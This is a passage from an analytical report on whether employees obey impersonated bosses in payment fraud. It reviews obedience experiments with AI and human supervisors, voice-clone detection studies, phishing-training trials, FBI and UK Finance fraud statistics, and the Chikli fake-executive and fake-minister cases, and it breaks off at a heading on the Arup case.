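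People resisted the AI more, but they still moved a quarter of the way towards what it asked for. Some of that movement may have been persuasion rather than obedience, because both supervisors gave a reason for the cut and some participants may have found it convincing.

The researchers explain the gap by perceived mind, meaning how much people believe a supervisor can plan and feel, but their evidence is mixed. In the third experiment, describing the human supervisor as poor at planning and empathy lowered adherence from 0.42 to 0.26, about the same as for the AI. But in the second, they gave the AI a human name and a human-sounding voice and said it could experience emotions. Participants saw it as having more of a mind, yet adherence was 0.27 both for this AI and for a more mechanical one. A simpler explanation for the result with the human supervisor is that people have less respect for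 one who plans poorly.

In an exploratory analysis, the gap between human and AI was especially wide among people who said they follow their superiors without objecting. This is worrying for fraud prevention because these people seem to respond to a human boss in particular, and they are presumably the employees a fraudster would most like to reach.

### Why the results differ

Two more comparisons make the pattern harder to explain. Haring and colleagues (2019) gave people the tiring job of finding targets in radar images and measured how long they kept going after a coach urged them on. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had an animated character or a human on video chat ask people to do up to 18 embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse.

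| Task | Under a machine | Under a human |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Maj and colleagues | 63% obeyed | 75% obeyed |
| Renaming files, Young and Cormier | 46% obeyed | 86% obeyed |
| Radar images, Haring and colleagues | 10 to 11 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Embarrassing tasks, Schneeberger and colleagues | About 45% did all 18 | About 45% did all 18 |
| Shocks to 150 volts, Grzyb and colleagues | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |
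| Single parent's pay cut, first experiment | Moved 24% of the way | Moved 31% of the way |

People obeyed machines less than they obeyed humans when the task was renaming files, which is harmless, but no less when the task was giving shocks. These results don't fit the plausible idea that people accept boring orders from machines but refuse orders to harm someone.

The type of task may explain more. Participants in the shock experiment had a fixed procedure and always knew which switch came next. The human resources officers had to choose a number, and they had already committed to a different one. An order that leaves room for judgement also lets people resist it partially, and the adherence score picks up slight resistance that a count of people who finished would miss.

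Physical presence could also matter. The human experimenter at Manitoba was an adult in a lab coat and the robot was the size of a toddler, whereas Schneeberger's human appeared only on a screen and did no better than the animated character. But the pay-cut experiments were entirely online, and the human still had an advantage. The simplest explanation is that people usually give machines less authority than humans, and that the shock experiment was too small, and its obedience rates too high, to detect the difference.

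Presenting a machine as an authority may even make it less persuasive. In the University of Toronto study *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, 32 volunteers worked on attention and memory tasks while a Pepper robot tried to influence their answers. The robot was less persuasive when the researchers presented it as an authority than when it behaved as a peer. But participants were free to ignore its suggestions and nobody pressed them to continue, so a robot that persuades poorly in this setting could still be able to keep people working on a task such as renaming files.

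### AI managers at work

Recent experiments on AI managers mostly measure what people think of the managers. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) asked participants to rate an AI manager after telling them it would pick the best player in a group task for a bonus. The pick was actually random. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* measured whether people intend to follow a dentist's aftercare instructions when an AI avatar delivers them, but intentions are a poor guide to obedience, as Hofling's study of nurses showed. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied actual moral decisions by 165 people, but going along with an opinion is different from carrying out an order.

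*From Tool to Agent* (2026) examines how workers experience AI in different roles. When AI systems assigned the work, following them became the default and departing from them became difficult, partly because of human managers. One complained about workers who ignored the system and did their own thing, because "it breaks everything for everyone else". Workers felt they were taking direction from a system they had little say in, and they had lost some of their contact with human managers, whom they used to be able to question or ask for an exception. An employee who obeys an AI manager in a workplace like this may mainly be obeying the people who insist that workers follow it.

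### From an open machine to a fake boss

This evidence counts against the strictest form of the deception reading, since a large share of people obeyed an authority that was not presented as human. Making a payment is also more like renaming a file than giving someone a shock, because it is routine and nobody cries out in pain.

But nearly all of these machines had the backing of someone entitled to put them in charge, and an impostor has none. The Manitoba participants who thought their robot was broken and carried on are the closest parallel to a clerk who doubts the caller. They had no reason to doubt that the researchers had put the robot there, though, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a clerk would do if he suspected the caller was a criminal.

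People usually obeyed humans more than machines, which suggests that passing as a person helps a fraudster. We can't infer from this how good the imitation has to be. The Manitoba experiment compared a man in a lab coat with a small plastic robot, whereas a criminal who clones the director's voice has to decide whether a better clone is worth the effort.

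## Does an impersonation have to be convincing to work?

Cloning software can usually imitate a particular person well enough to fool listeners who don't know the speaker. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

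### Telling a clone from a real voice

Nobody had warned those listeners that some of the voices might be artificial. A second group of 300 knew that they were listening for AI, heard one clip at a time and had to say whether each was real. On average they were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. This is how a typical listener from that group would sort 100 clips of each kind:

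| | Answers "AI" | Answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cloned voices | 61 (hits) | 39 (misses) |
| 100 real voices | 33 (false alarms) | 67 (correct) |

The hit rate is the share of fakes that the listener calls fake, here 61%. The false alarm rate is the share of real voices that the listener calls fake, here 33%. Overall accuracy is the share of all voices that the listener identifies correctly, here (61 + 67) / 200 = 64%. A listener who answered "AI" every time would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, but an accuracy of only 50%.

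Psychologists often combine the two rates into a single measure of how well someone can tell the two kinds apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the listener cannot tell fake voices from real ones. The averages from Barrington and colleagues give roughly 0.27 − (−0.45) = 0.72, which is a little better than guessing.

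False alarms are a bigger problem in an office than in a laboratory because nearly all calls there are genuine. Suppose one in every 1,000 calls from the finance director is a clone. At these rates, a clerk would have a 61% chance of suspecting the clone, but he would also suspect about 326 of the 999 genuine calls. He could hardly challenge his boss on a third of her calls, so he would probably learn to ignore his suspicions.

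Listeners did even worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, where 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls, half of them read by AI voices. They classified 37.5% correctly, which the researchers describe as below chance. But participants could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% is not a fair benchmark. A more informative measure is d′, which reflects how well listeners could tell the two kinds of voice apart. It was about zero, although the study used only two AI voices and two human ones. Many participants took pauses and "ums" as signs of a real person, but the scripts for both kinds of voice included the same "ums".

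Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that voice clones can sound as real as human recordings. Listeners also rated AI-generated voices as more dominant than human ones, and some of them as more trustworthy, which would help a criminal who is giving orders. However, the team removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings to make them easier to compare, and this took away some of what makes a human voice sound human.

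Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated headshots from real ones. Results for video vary more. In some studies people did only slightly better than chance, but in a large study of faked political speeches, participants were right at least 80% of the time. Their familiarity with the politicians may have helped.

The clerk knows the finance director's voice, whereas the listeners in the voice studies above were judging strangers. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online content creator and played it to 65 of the creator's followers. Many recognised the voice but pointed out where it differed from the original. The cloned voice brought their ratings of the character's trustworthiness or competence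 no closer to the creator's than an unfamiliar voice did. But these participants could see they were watching an animated character, and many found its face stiff. A clerk on the phone sees no face and may be thinking mainly about the payment.

### Do people act on calls they doubt?

People's poor detection of fake calls does not settle whether an impersonation has to be convincing, because people may also act on calls they don't believe. The experiment that researchers cite most often as evidence of this is *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019). The team placed automated calls to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University. The recorded caller claimed to be from either the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, or an invented university payroll office, and asked staff to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security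 number.

In total, 148 people entered digits. A second recording then told them that the call was an experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them. Of the 72 who answered, 35 said yes and 37 said no. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reported that most of these respondents had remained suspicious.

This is weaker evidence of compliance despite doubt than it appears. To protect participants, the system recorded only that they had pressed a key, and a few said they had entered false digits, which is not compliance. People also answered the question after learning that the call was a scam, when admitting they had believed it would be embarrassing. Tu and colleagues set the 37 aside and counted the other 111 as "possibly tricked". If all 37 had entered their real digits, at least a quarter of the people who complied would have done so while unconvinced,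 but if none had, the experiment would not have found anyone who complied despite doubt.

The experiment is more useful for judging whether a scam call has to sound good. The researchers tried ten versions of the call, each on 300 phones.

| What changed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|
| IRS message in a synthetic voice or a human voice | 2 of 300 or 6 of 300 |
| Human voice with an Indian accent or an American accent | 3 of 300 or 6 of 300 |
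| No caller name or "W-2 Administration" on the phone's screen | 21 of 300 or 31 of 300 |
| Call from the IRS or from the university's payroll office | 3 of 600 or 39 of 600 |

Chance could explain the first three differences, although so few people were tricked that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the voice. Chance could not explain the last difference. The payroll calls came from a local number and those IRS calls from a Washington one, which may account for part of that difference. But the researchers also sent an IRS message from a local number in the same synthetic voice, and it tricked 6 of 300 people, compared with 21 for the payroll office's warning about withheld pay.

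A robotic voice with a believable local story did better than a human voice claiming to be from the IRS. The IRS has far more power over people than a payroll office does, but most of those who explained why they hadn't believed the fake IRS calls said the IRS doesn't phone people like this. A plausible story seems to have mattered more than the caller's claimed authority or how human the voice sounded.

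*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment, which used an invented agency called the "US Retirement Protection Task Force". The researchers contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6. A live caller warned them of suspicious activity on their retirement file. Of the 203 who answered or phoned in, 106 went along with the call, and nearly three-quarters of those gave out personal information. The other 97 were sceptical and gave nothing.

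Yu and colleagues counted anyone who gave out the last four digits of a Social Security number as having gone along, however suspicious that person had been. The sceptical group could therefore contain only people who had refused, which is why doubt appears to have protected everyone who felt it. The results show that a caller can succeed without a real identity to copy, but they don't show how often people comply while doubting.

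*International Students and Scams* (2025) gives some support to the view that an impersonation has to deceive people to work. In it, 32 of 48 students reported talking to a scam caller and hanging up once they identified the scam. In the Arup case, too, an employee who was suspicious at first reportedly paid only after a deepfaked video call reassured him. But recognising a scam is different from vaguely doubting a call. The clerk who noticed that the line sounded flat had not identified a scam, and nobody knows how many people in his position go ahead.

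Some people go ahead even when they have doubts. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) takes its title from one victim's account of doing so. This person went ahead because they needed work, which has little to do with obeying anyone. To show that obedience to authority explains such cases, researchers would need evidence that people override their doubts because of who seems to be asking.

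To measure this, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are that the caller is genuine, just before they act. The question itself might make people suspicious, so the researchers would also need a comparison group that isn't asked. Neither Tu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues asked people this before they acted.

### Does an authority cue make people more likely to comply?

Another way to test the compliance reading is to add an authority cue to a request and change nothing else. If people are responding to authority, more of them should comply.

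In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Half of the visitors used authority in their request, which had no significant effect. Even so, 62.5% of the employees who had not been warned beforehand handed over their keys.

The same research group found similar willingness on the telephone. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, students rang university researchers, gave a name, and told them that their computer was sending out spam. The callers then directed them to a website to download a program to fix it. Of the 26 people who had not seen a warning, or didn't remember one, 12 installed the program. The callers claimed no title, although anybody who offers to fix a work computer probably sounds like the IT department.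 The experiment did not vary the callers' apparent authority, so it can't show how much that impression contributed.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by the same European group. Staff did something unsafe, such as clicking a link, in response to 5.1% of them. The team then correlated features of the emails with these failures:

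| Feature of the email | Correlation with failure (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Appeal to helpfulness | 0.070 |
| Apparent internal sender | 0.060 |
| Personal details | 0.046 |
| Curiosity | 0.024 |
| Fear | 0.020 |
| Authority or urgency | No meaningful relationship (p > 0.7) |

All of these correlations are tiny. The largest, for appeals to helpfulness, has a square of 0.0049, so it accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in who failed.

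The result for authority is less informative than the sample size suggests, because Tóth and colleagues used the label very broadly. They classed a DHL delivery notice, a Zoom webinar and a Halloween raffle as authoritative, but not an email headed "Quick approval / Call follow-up", which reads much more like a message from a manager. That email had a failure rate of 10.6%, about twice the average. Their analysis is a fair test of whether official-looking emails do better than other emails, but not a good test of whether employees act on what appears to be an order from their boss.

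In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) showed 12 people in Munich 25 fake messages that covered five kinds of appeal and five ways of delivering them. In the authority messages, a chief financial officer asked the recipient to open a financial report urgently. Participants said they would respond to 13.3% of these, the lowest rate of the five appeals, compared with 40% of the greed messages, which offered early access to an Amazon sale. Only 1 of the 12 said they would respond to the officer's request when it came as an AI-generated voice message.

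These are only stated intentions, which proved unreliable in Hofling's study of nurses. The officer also had no real authority in this setting. Participants pretended to have a different name but otherwise answered as themselves, so most were presumably hearing from the finance chief of a company they did not work for. In Knowles's terms, they were outside the domain of his authority. Several objected that the message had come through the wrong channel, and one said it should have been an email instead of a voice message. That is a sensible reaction, but a criminal could avoid it by using the usual channel.

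Two older studies found that authority does make a difference. Marcus Butavicius and colleagues asked people to judge whether links in emails were safe, which measured belief rather than compliance. Emails that invoked authority misled them more than emails that appealed to scarcity or to what other people were doing. Emma Williams and colleagues found that employees at a large organisation were more likely to click on a simulated phishing email when it contained authority cues.

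Tóth and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect staff having since become used to the trick, and cite another workplace study that reached a similar conclusion. But familiarity, usefulness and a plausible internal sender seem to matter at least as much as rank. *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), the University of Twente's summary of Jan-Willem Bullée's doctoral research, reports that personalising a phishing email made it 50% more effective.

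### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory offers an explanation for all this compliance that doesn't depend on obedience or a convincing impersonation. It holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a claim that conflicts with what they already know. Without such a trigger, they don't consider whether the other person might be lying. In studies, people asked to sort truths from lies are right about 54% of the time on average, and they do better on the truths because they tend to answer "true".

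Levine argues that this habit usually serves people well because most of what they hear is honest. If one call in 1,000 is a clone, a clerk who trusts every caller makes one mistake in 1,000 calls. A clerk who judges each voice as well as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study makes more than 300, nearly always by doubting a genuine call. Trusting every caller is therefore more accurate, even though the one mistake could cost £180,000.

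Levine's account is the strongest rival to the compliance reading because it also predicts that the clerk will pay without checking. On the compliance reading, he treats the call as an order and stops considering whether to carry it out. On Levine's account, it never occurs to him that the caller might be an impostor, and he would have trusted a supplier or a colleague just as much.

The experiments on keys and software fit Levine's account better. About half or more of the unwarned employees complied, even though the telephone callers claimed no title and adding an authority cue to the requests for keys made no significant difference to compliance. If the employees had been obeying rank, they should have needed some sign of it.

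But truth-default theory also suggests that a fake can work even when people are capable of recognising it. Yu and colleagues used an agency that did not exist, and Tu and colleagues had some success with a robotic payroll office. Some of the people who fell for these calls could probably have seen through them if they had thought to examine them. The quality of the imitation wasn't the main reason they were deceived.

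Detection scores are therefore a poor guide to what happens on an ordinary call. The listeners who had to spot AI voices knew that some of the clips were fake, and they answered "real" only 53% of the time. Someone answering a phone at work starts out assuming that the caller is real and may never examine the voice, so P(believe) in the formula for the clerk's decision can be high even when the imitation is mediocre. A better clone helps mostly by removing things that would make the clerk suspicious, such as the flat sound on the line.

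If belief were all that mattered, doubt would usually end the fraud, so the theory has more trouble explaining people who become suspicious and comply anyway. The best candidates are the 37 unconvinced people in the Arizona experiment, but some of them may have typed in false digits and so not really complied.

I think truth-default theory explains more of the telephone and email evidence than obedience does, at least until someone becomes uneasy. Authority may matter more after that. Checking on an unknown caller takes a few minutes, but questioning the finance director means suggesting, apparently to her face, that she might be a criminal. Milgram's participants found that hard. The experiments on authority cues did not test this kind of confrontation, because they used strangers, generic emails or a finance chief the participants did not work for.

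### Does training help?

Training would reduce belief in fake calls if it taught people to hear the difference between a cloned voice and a real one, but the results so far are discouraging. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make the listeners any better at identifying it. The researchers hope that longer or more specialised training could make use of the difference the brain picks up. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, participants who had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong, hardly better than the group as a whole.

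Trials with phishing emails are much larger. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial of simulated phishing on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Staff in the training groups who clicked a phishing link saw a page with advice on spotting such emails, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

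On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 27.7% fell for one about a new dress code and 30.8% for one about a change to vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the vacation email, which fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group. It is hard to train staff to ignore announcements like these because they are supposed to read the ones their employer sends.

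The effect was small partly because few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital also required all employees to take a longer annual security course, and Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently someone had taken it and whether they clicked.

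Tóth and colleagues report a much better result. At their 20 companies, anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. Compulsory training may work better than a page that people can close, but this study had no untrained control group. The emails also differed from month to month, and in the hospital trial the failure rate depended heavily on which email was sent.

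The finding that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again is weak evidence that they learned from it. Only 5.1% of the emails succeeded overall, so someone with average risk who received five more would have a 77% chance of avoiding them all without learning anything (0.949⁵ ≈ 0.77).

In an earlier trial with 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that voluntary training of this kind did not help and may have done some harm. According to Ho and colleagues, Lain's team later found a small benefit from training in a smaller study. But emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists. Truth-default theory would predict this, since a reminder can make people suspicious without teaching them anything about fakes.

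Teaching people to pause may therefore be more useful than teaching them what to look for. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 university students and staff. Ten days after training, the researchers sent a fake email asking for login details. Participants who had received mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those who had learned rules for spotting phishing or had received no training. Ten days is a short time, though, and nobody was under pressure from an apparent boss.

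The effect of a warning can also fade quickly. Before the telephone experiment at Twente, Bullée and colleagues gave some staff a leaflet about scams and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Of the staff warned one week before the call, 1 of 11 installed the caller's software, compared with 6 of 11 warned two weeks before and 12 of 26 in the control group. These groups are so small that a few different decisions would change the pattern. The researchers also put anyone who didn't remember the warning in the control group, which makes the comparison less reliable. But it means that the six people who installed the software after two weeks remembered the warning and still did not verify the request.

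## How much payment fraud involves AI-made impersonation?

Criminals were stealing large sums through business email compromise (BEC) before they could clone a voice, and most victims who report it still don't mention AI. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints that mention AI account for about 1% of BEC losses. The true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### How the fraud works without AI

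The criminal first needs an email address that the company will trust. He can break into a real account, forge the sender's name or register an address that closely resembles a real one. CBS News' *Man explains how China helped his $2 billion con game* mentions addresses that end in .co instead of .com and names off by a single letter. The fraud then usually takes one of two forms.

In supplier fraud, which British banks call invoice and mandate fraud, the criminal finds a bill that the victim owes and writes to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The victim then pays the bill into the criminal's account. Home buyers face the same trick. The FBI describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who received instructions in March 2025, apparently from the title company handling the sale, to wire more than $1.3 million. Other buyers wired over $449,000 in August after an email from someone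 posing as their attorneys. Neither fraud required AI, and the FBI doesn't mention it in either case.

The other form is CEO fraud, as in the finance director's call, and only this form is a clear case of obedience. A supplier has no power over the clerk, who pays because paying invoices is his job and nothing about the fake invoice looks odd, as truth-default theory predicts. He may be following a standing instruction to pay the company's bills, but that instruction is genuine and didn't come from the criminal. Even some cases of CEO fraud may not involve obedience, because the label only records who the criminal claimed to be. A clerk might pay a routine request from the chief executive as automatically as he pays an invoice.

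### Fake bosses and fake invoices

The FBI counts both forms as BEC, so its totals can't show how much of the money went to impostors who posed as someone of higher rank. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from British banks and payment firms, counts them separately.

| Year | CEO fraud: losses | CEO fraud: cases | Invoice and mandate fraud: losses | Invoice and mandate fraud: cases |
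|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £4.8m | 357 | £68.8m | 4,721 |
| 2021 | £12.7m | 461 | £56.7m | 4,330 |
| 2022 | £13.4m | 432 | £49.5m | 3,340 |
| 2023 | £11.6m | 411 | £50.3m | 3,110 |
| 2024 | £11.9m | 277 | £43.1m | 2,361 |
| 2025 | £5.6m | 197 | £41.3m | 2,305 |

Some of these victims were private individuals. On business accounts alone, invoice fraud cost £28.0 million in 2025, nearly six times the £4.8 million lost to CEO fraud. The average CEO fraud on a business account took about £28,000, compared with £23,000 for an invoice fraud, so impersonating an executive does not seem to bring in vastly larger sums. Obedience to a fake executive explains only a small part of payment fraud against British companies.

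Authority matters more in frauds against the public. Criminals posing as police officers or bank staff took £55.5 million in 2025, £50.0 million of it from personal accounts. UK Finance puts both impersonations in one category, so the figure doesn't separate authority based on rank from authority based on expertise. A police officer can give orders, whereas someone from the bank's fraud team mostly relies on seeming to know more than the customer.

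Losses to CEO fraud more than halved in 2025, when voice cloning was already cheap and good. This is evidence against the view that cloned executives are driving a wave of payment fraud, but it is limited. There were fewer than 200 cases, so a handful of large ones could change the total substantially. UK Finance counts only frauds in which somebody lost money, so its figures would miss a surge in failed attempts. It also credits the fall partly to banks' investment in better defences, including warnings during payment and the payee check, which compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account.

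UK Finance's data on where frauds begin are also inconclusive. Between 2022 and 2025, frauds that started with a phone call or text fell from 45% to 28% of losses from payments that victims authorised. But the share from frauds of unknown origin rose from 4% to 24%, and some of those may also have started by phone. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which wrote one of the report's forewords, warn that criminals use AI to create convincing impersonations, but UK Finance publishes no count of such cases.

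### The FBI's 1%

The FBI does publish one. In 2025 it began tagging complaints that refer to AI, and 135 of the 24,768 complaints about BEC did so. The share of the money is:

$30,256,592 / $3,046,598,558 ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints citing AI | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3,046.6m | $30.3m | 1.0% | 0.5% |
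| Government impersonation | $797.9m | $7.1m | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Investment fraud | $8,648.6m | $632.0m | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893.3m | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Of the FBI's categories, government impersonation relies most purely on authority, since the criminal poses as an official to collect or extort money. Its AI share is as low as that of business email compromise (BEC).

The obvious problem is that people can report AI only if they notice it. A clerk who receives a fluent email from the chief executive has no way of knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a good clone sounds like the person it copies. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* concludes that the FBI's method almost certainly undercounts AI. The size of the undercount matters a great deal. If victims recognise and mention AI in a fraction r of the losses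 that involve it, and nobody mentions it by mistake, then:

true AI share = 1% / r

The true share is 2% if victims spot AI in half of those losses, 10% if they spot it in a tenth, and 50% if they spot it in a fiftieth. Nobody has measured this rate, r, for this kind of fraud, and we can't estimate it from the voice studies because their listeners were expecting fakes.

AI-related losses made up only $632 million of the more than $8 billion in the FBI's investment fraud figures. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the gap can't demonstrate it, because it would be the same if criminals had not used AI in the other cases.

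The contrast between 7% and 1% also doesn't show that investment fraudsters use AI seven times as much, because their use of it may be easier to discover. They often use fake videos of celebrities, which a victim may later see exposed as fakes, while a fraudulent payment request may leave behind only an email. The FBI's definition also covers any complaint that refers to AI, including one about a bogus "AI trading" scheme that didn't use AI to deceive the victim. The investment figure could therefore be too high or too low.

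Many victims never report the crime, which makes the dollar totals too small but doesn't necessarily change AI's share of them. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that true losses are more than seven times the reported ones. The federation puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about 4.3% of its total. That is the same share as in the FBI's data, because both numbers are larger than the FBI's by about the same factor. Unreported cases would change the share only if victims of AI fraud were more or less likely than others to come forward. A company that paid a deepfake might keep quiet out of embarrassment, or it might be more willing to report the fraud because a deepfake sounds impossible to resist.

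Losses in AI-related BEC complaints averaged about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all BEC complaints. AI may help criminals take more, but companies also investigate large losses more thoroughly and so are more likely to discover that AI was involved. With only 135 AI-related complaints, one or two huge cases could also raise the average.

Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not show how many succeeded because of it. The FBI's examples of AI in BEC include emails written by chatbots as well as cloned voices. If a criminal uses a chatbot only to tidy up his grammar, the clerk might have paid without it. The $30 million therefore does not measure how much was stolen through AI-made impersonations of authority, let alone how much of that an ordinary impostor could not have stolen.

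Victims can report a loss without recognising that AI was involved, so total losses avoid that problem. BEC losses reported to the FBI were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Losses therefore rose by about 3% over two years, and complaints by 15%, while cloning and chatbots improved greatly. If AI had transformed this fraud, we would expect a larger rise in losses. However, AI may have cancelled out a fall in losses that better defences would otherwise have produced. The British figures can't rule this out either.

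### Impersonating a boss by telephone

Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli con man, deceived people over the phone by claiming to hold high rank. CBS News describes his first big success, drawing on court documents and his own account. On 25 July 2005, a man rang the manager of a branch of La Banque Postale in Paris and said he was the bank's chief executive. He told her that he needed her help with a secret terrorism investigation and that an agent called Paul would contact her. Suicide bombers had attacked London less than three weeks earlier. The caller also knew details of past meetings, which convinced her that he was genuine.

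Paul called her 43 times over the next three days. On 28 July she put €358,000 in a bag, took a taxi to a café and passed the money under the partition of a toilet stall to a woman who knew the password. She then waited for Paul on the terrace of a bistro, where he had promised to return the notes after scanning them.

A former director of another bank, Crédit Lyonnais, told a French court a similar story. According to The Local, a man claiming to be the bank's president told her to do everything a secret agent asked, and she handed €1 million to a stranger in the bathroom of a bar.

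These cases are about as close to obedience as fraud gets. The supposed agent had no rank at either bank, so he relied on the fake president's authority. A bank president has no right to have cash delivered to a toilet, so the order was well outside what Knowles would call his domain.

Chikli credits "the power of persuasion". He told the Associated Press that he threatened, bullied and seduced the employees who took his calls. He has reason to flatter himself, but the terrorism story did give the managers a reason to help, and the 43 calls suggest that a bare order wasn't enough. The cases are evidence that impersonating someone of high rank works when combined with a good story and relentless pressure, but we can't tell from them how well the impersonation would have worked alone.

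Most of his targets did not lose money. In 2015 a French court convicted him of taking €6.1 million from five companies and trying to take more than €70 million from at least 33 others. About one in eight attempts succeeded, although some of the others failed only at the last moment.

### The minister in the silicone mask

By then Chikli was living in Israel, and investigators say he had moved on to impersonating Jean-Yves Le Drian, France's defence minister. The BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions* describes how someone posing as one of Le Drian's aides would phone a wealthy or powerful person and arrange a conversation with the minister. The "minister" then asked for money to ransom hostages in the Middle East, and said the payment had to be secret because France officially doesn't pay ransoms.

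The gang also made video calls to some targets. A man in a custom-made silicone mask sat in a copy of the minister's office, with flags and a portrait of the president. He stayed in poor light at some distance from the camera, and the gang kept the calls short and the connection bad.

The mask made the case famous, but it may not have helped the fraudsters get any money. George Herald's *Seven to stand trial over French fake politician scam* (2019) reports that investigators found the people who paid had dealt with the fake minister only by telephone, never on video. Guy-Petrus Lignac, from a family of wine producers, did see the fake minister and found the likeness convincing. He didn't pay, but said he might have if the man had asked for less. Senegal's president, Macky Sall, caught the impostor because the caller addressed him as *vous*, while he and Le Drian used the informal *tu*.

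The gang didn't choose at random who would see the mask, and it may have saved the video for people who already had doubts, so this isn't a fair test of realism. Still, the fraud could succeed without a convincing face, and a convincing face wasn't enough to fool Lignac.

A Paris court found in 2020 that Chikli and an accomplice, Anthony Lasarevitsch, had masterminded the fraud. Courthouse News reports that an appeal court upheld the finding but cut Chikli's sentence from 11 years to 10. Mediapart gives the total as €55 million from three victims, well below the BBC's earlier estimate of €80 million. The gang had approached more than 150 people and organisations, so at most 2% paid, at an average of roughly €18 million each. This kind of fraud can be profitable even when P(act) is very low, because calls cost little and one success can bring in millions.

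The Le Drian fraud is weaker evidence for obedience than the bank cases. A French minister can't give orders to the Aga Khan or a Turkish businessman, two of the victims who paid. He can only ask for help, and the impersonator asked them to help save lives. The minister's office made the story credible, but the victims may have paid because they thought it was the right thing to do, which is closer to persuasion built on a false identity.

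Old methods were therefore enough to cause very large losses, but AI may still make this kind of fraud more effective. If cloned voices had convinced three more of those 150 targets, the number of victims would have doubled while the success rate stayed below 5%. Cloning would probably help least with people who had never heard Le Drian speak, and the BBC suggests that the gang chose him partly because he was fairly obscure abroad. It should help more when the target is a clerk who talks every week to the finance director being impersonated. Cloning a voice would not have prevented mistakes in what the caller said, such as addressing Macky Sall as *vous*.

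AI could also allow people without Chikli's nerve or acting training to commit this kind of fraud. He or his accomplices had to make every call themselves, but software that can hold a conversation in an imitated voice could make 43 calls to each of a thousand branch managers.

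## What happened inside the largest known cases?

Three cases are public in enough detail to follow from the victim's side. In January 2024, criminals took HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the engineering firm Arup. In February 2026, they took about €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. In the third case, an indictment made public in New York in November 2026 accuses three men of taking part in a series of frauds worth about $129 million. All of them began with a message from a supposed senior executive about a secret deal, and the criminals never relied on that message alone.

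### Arup

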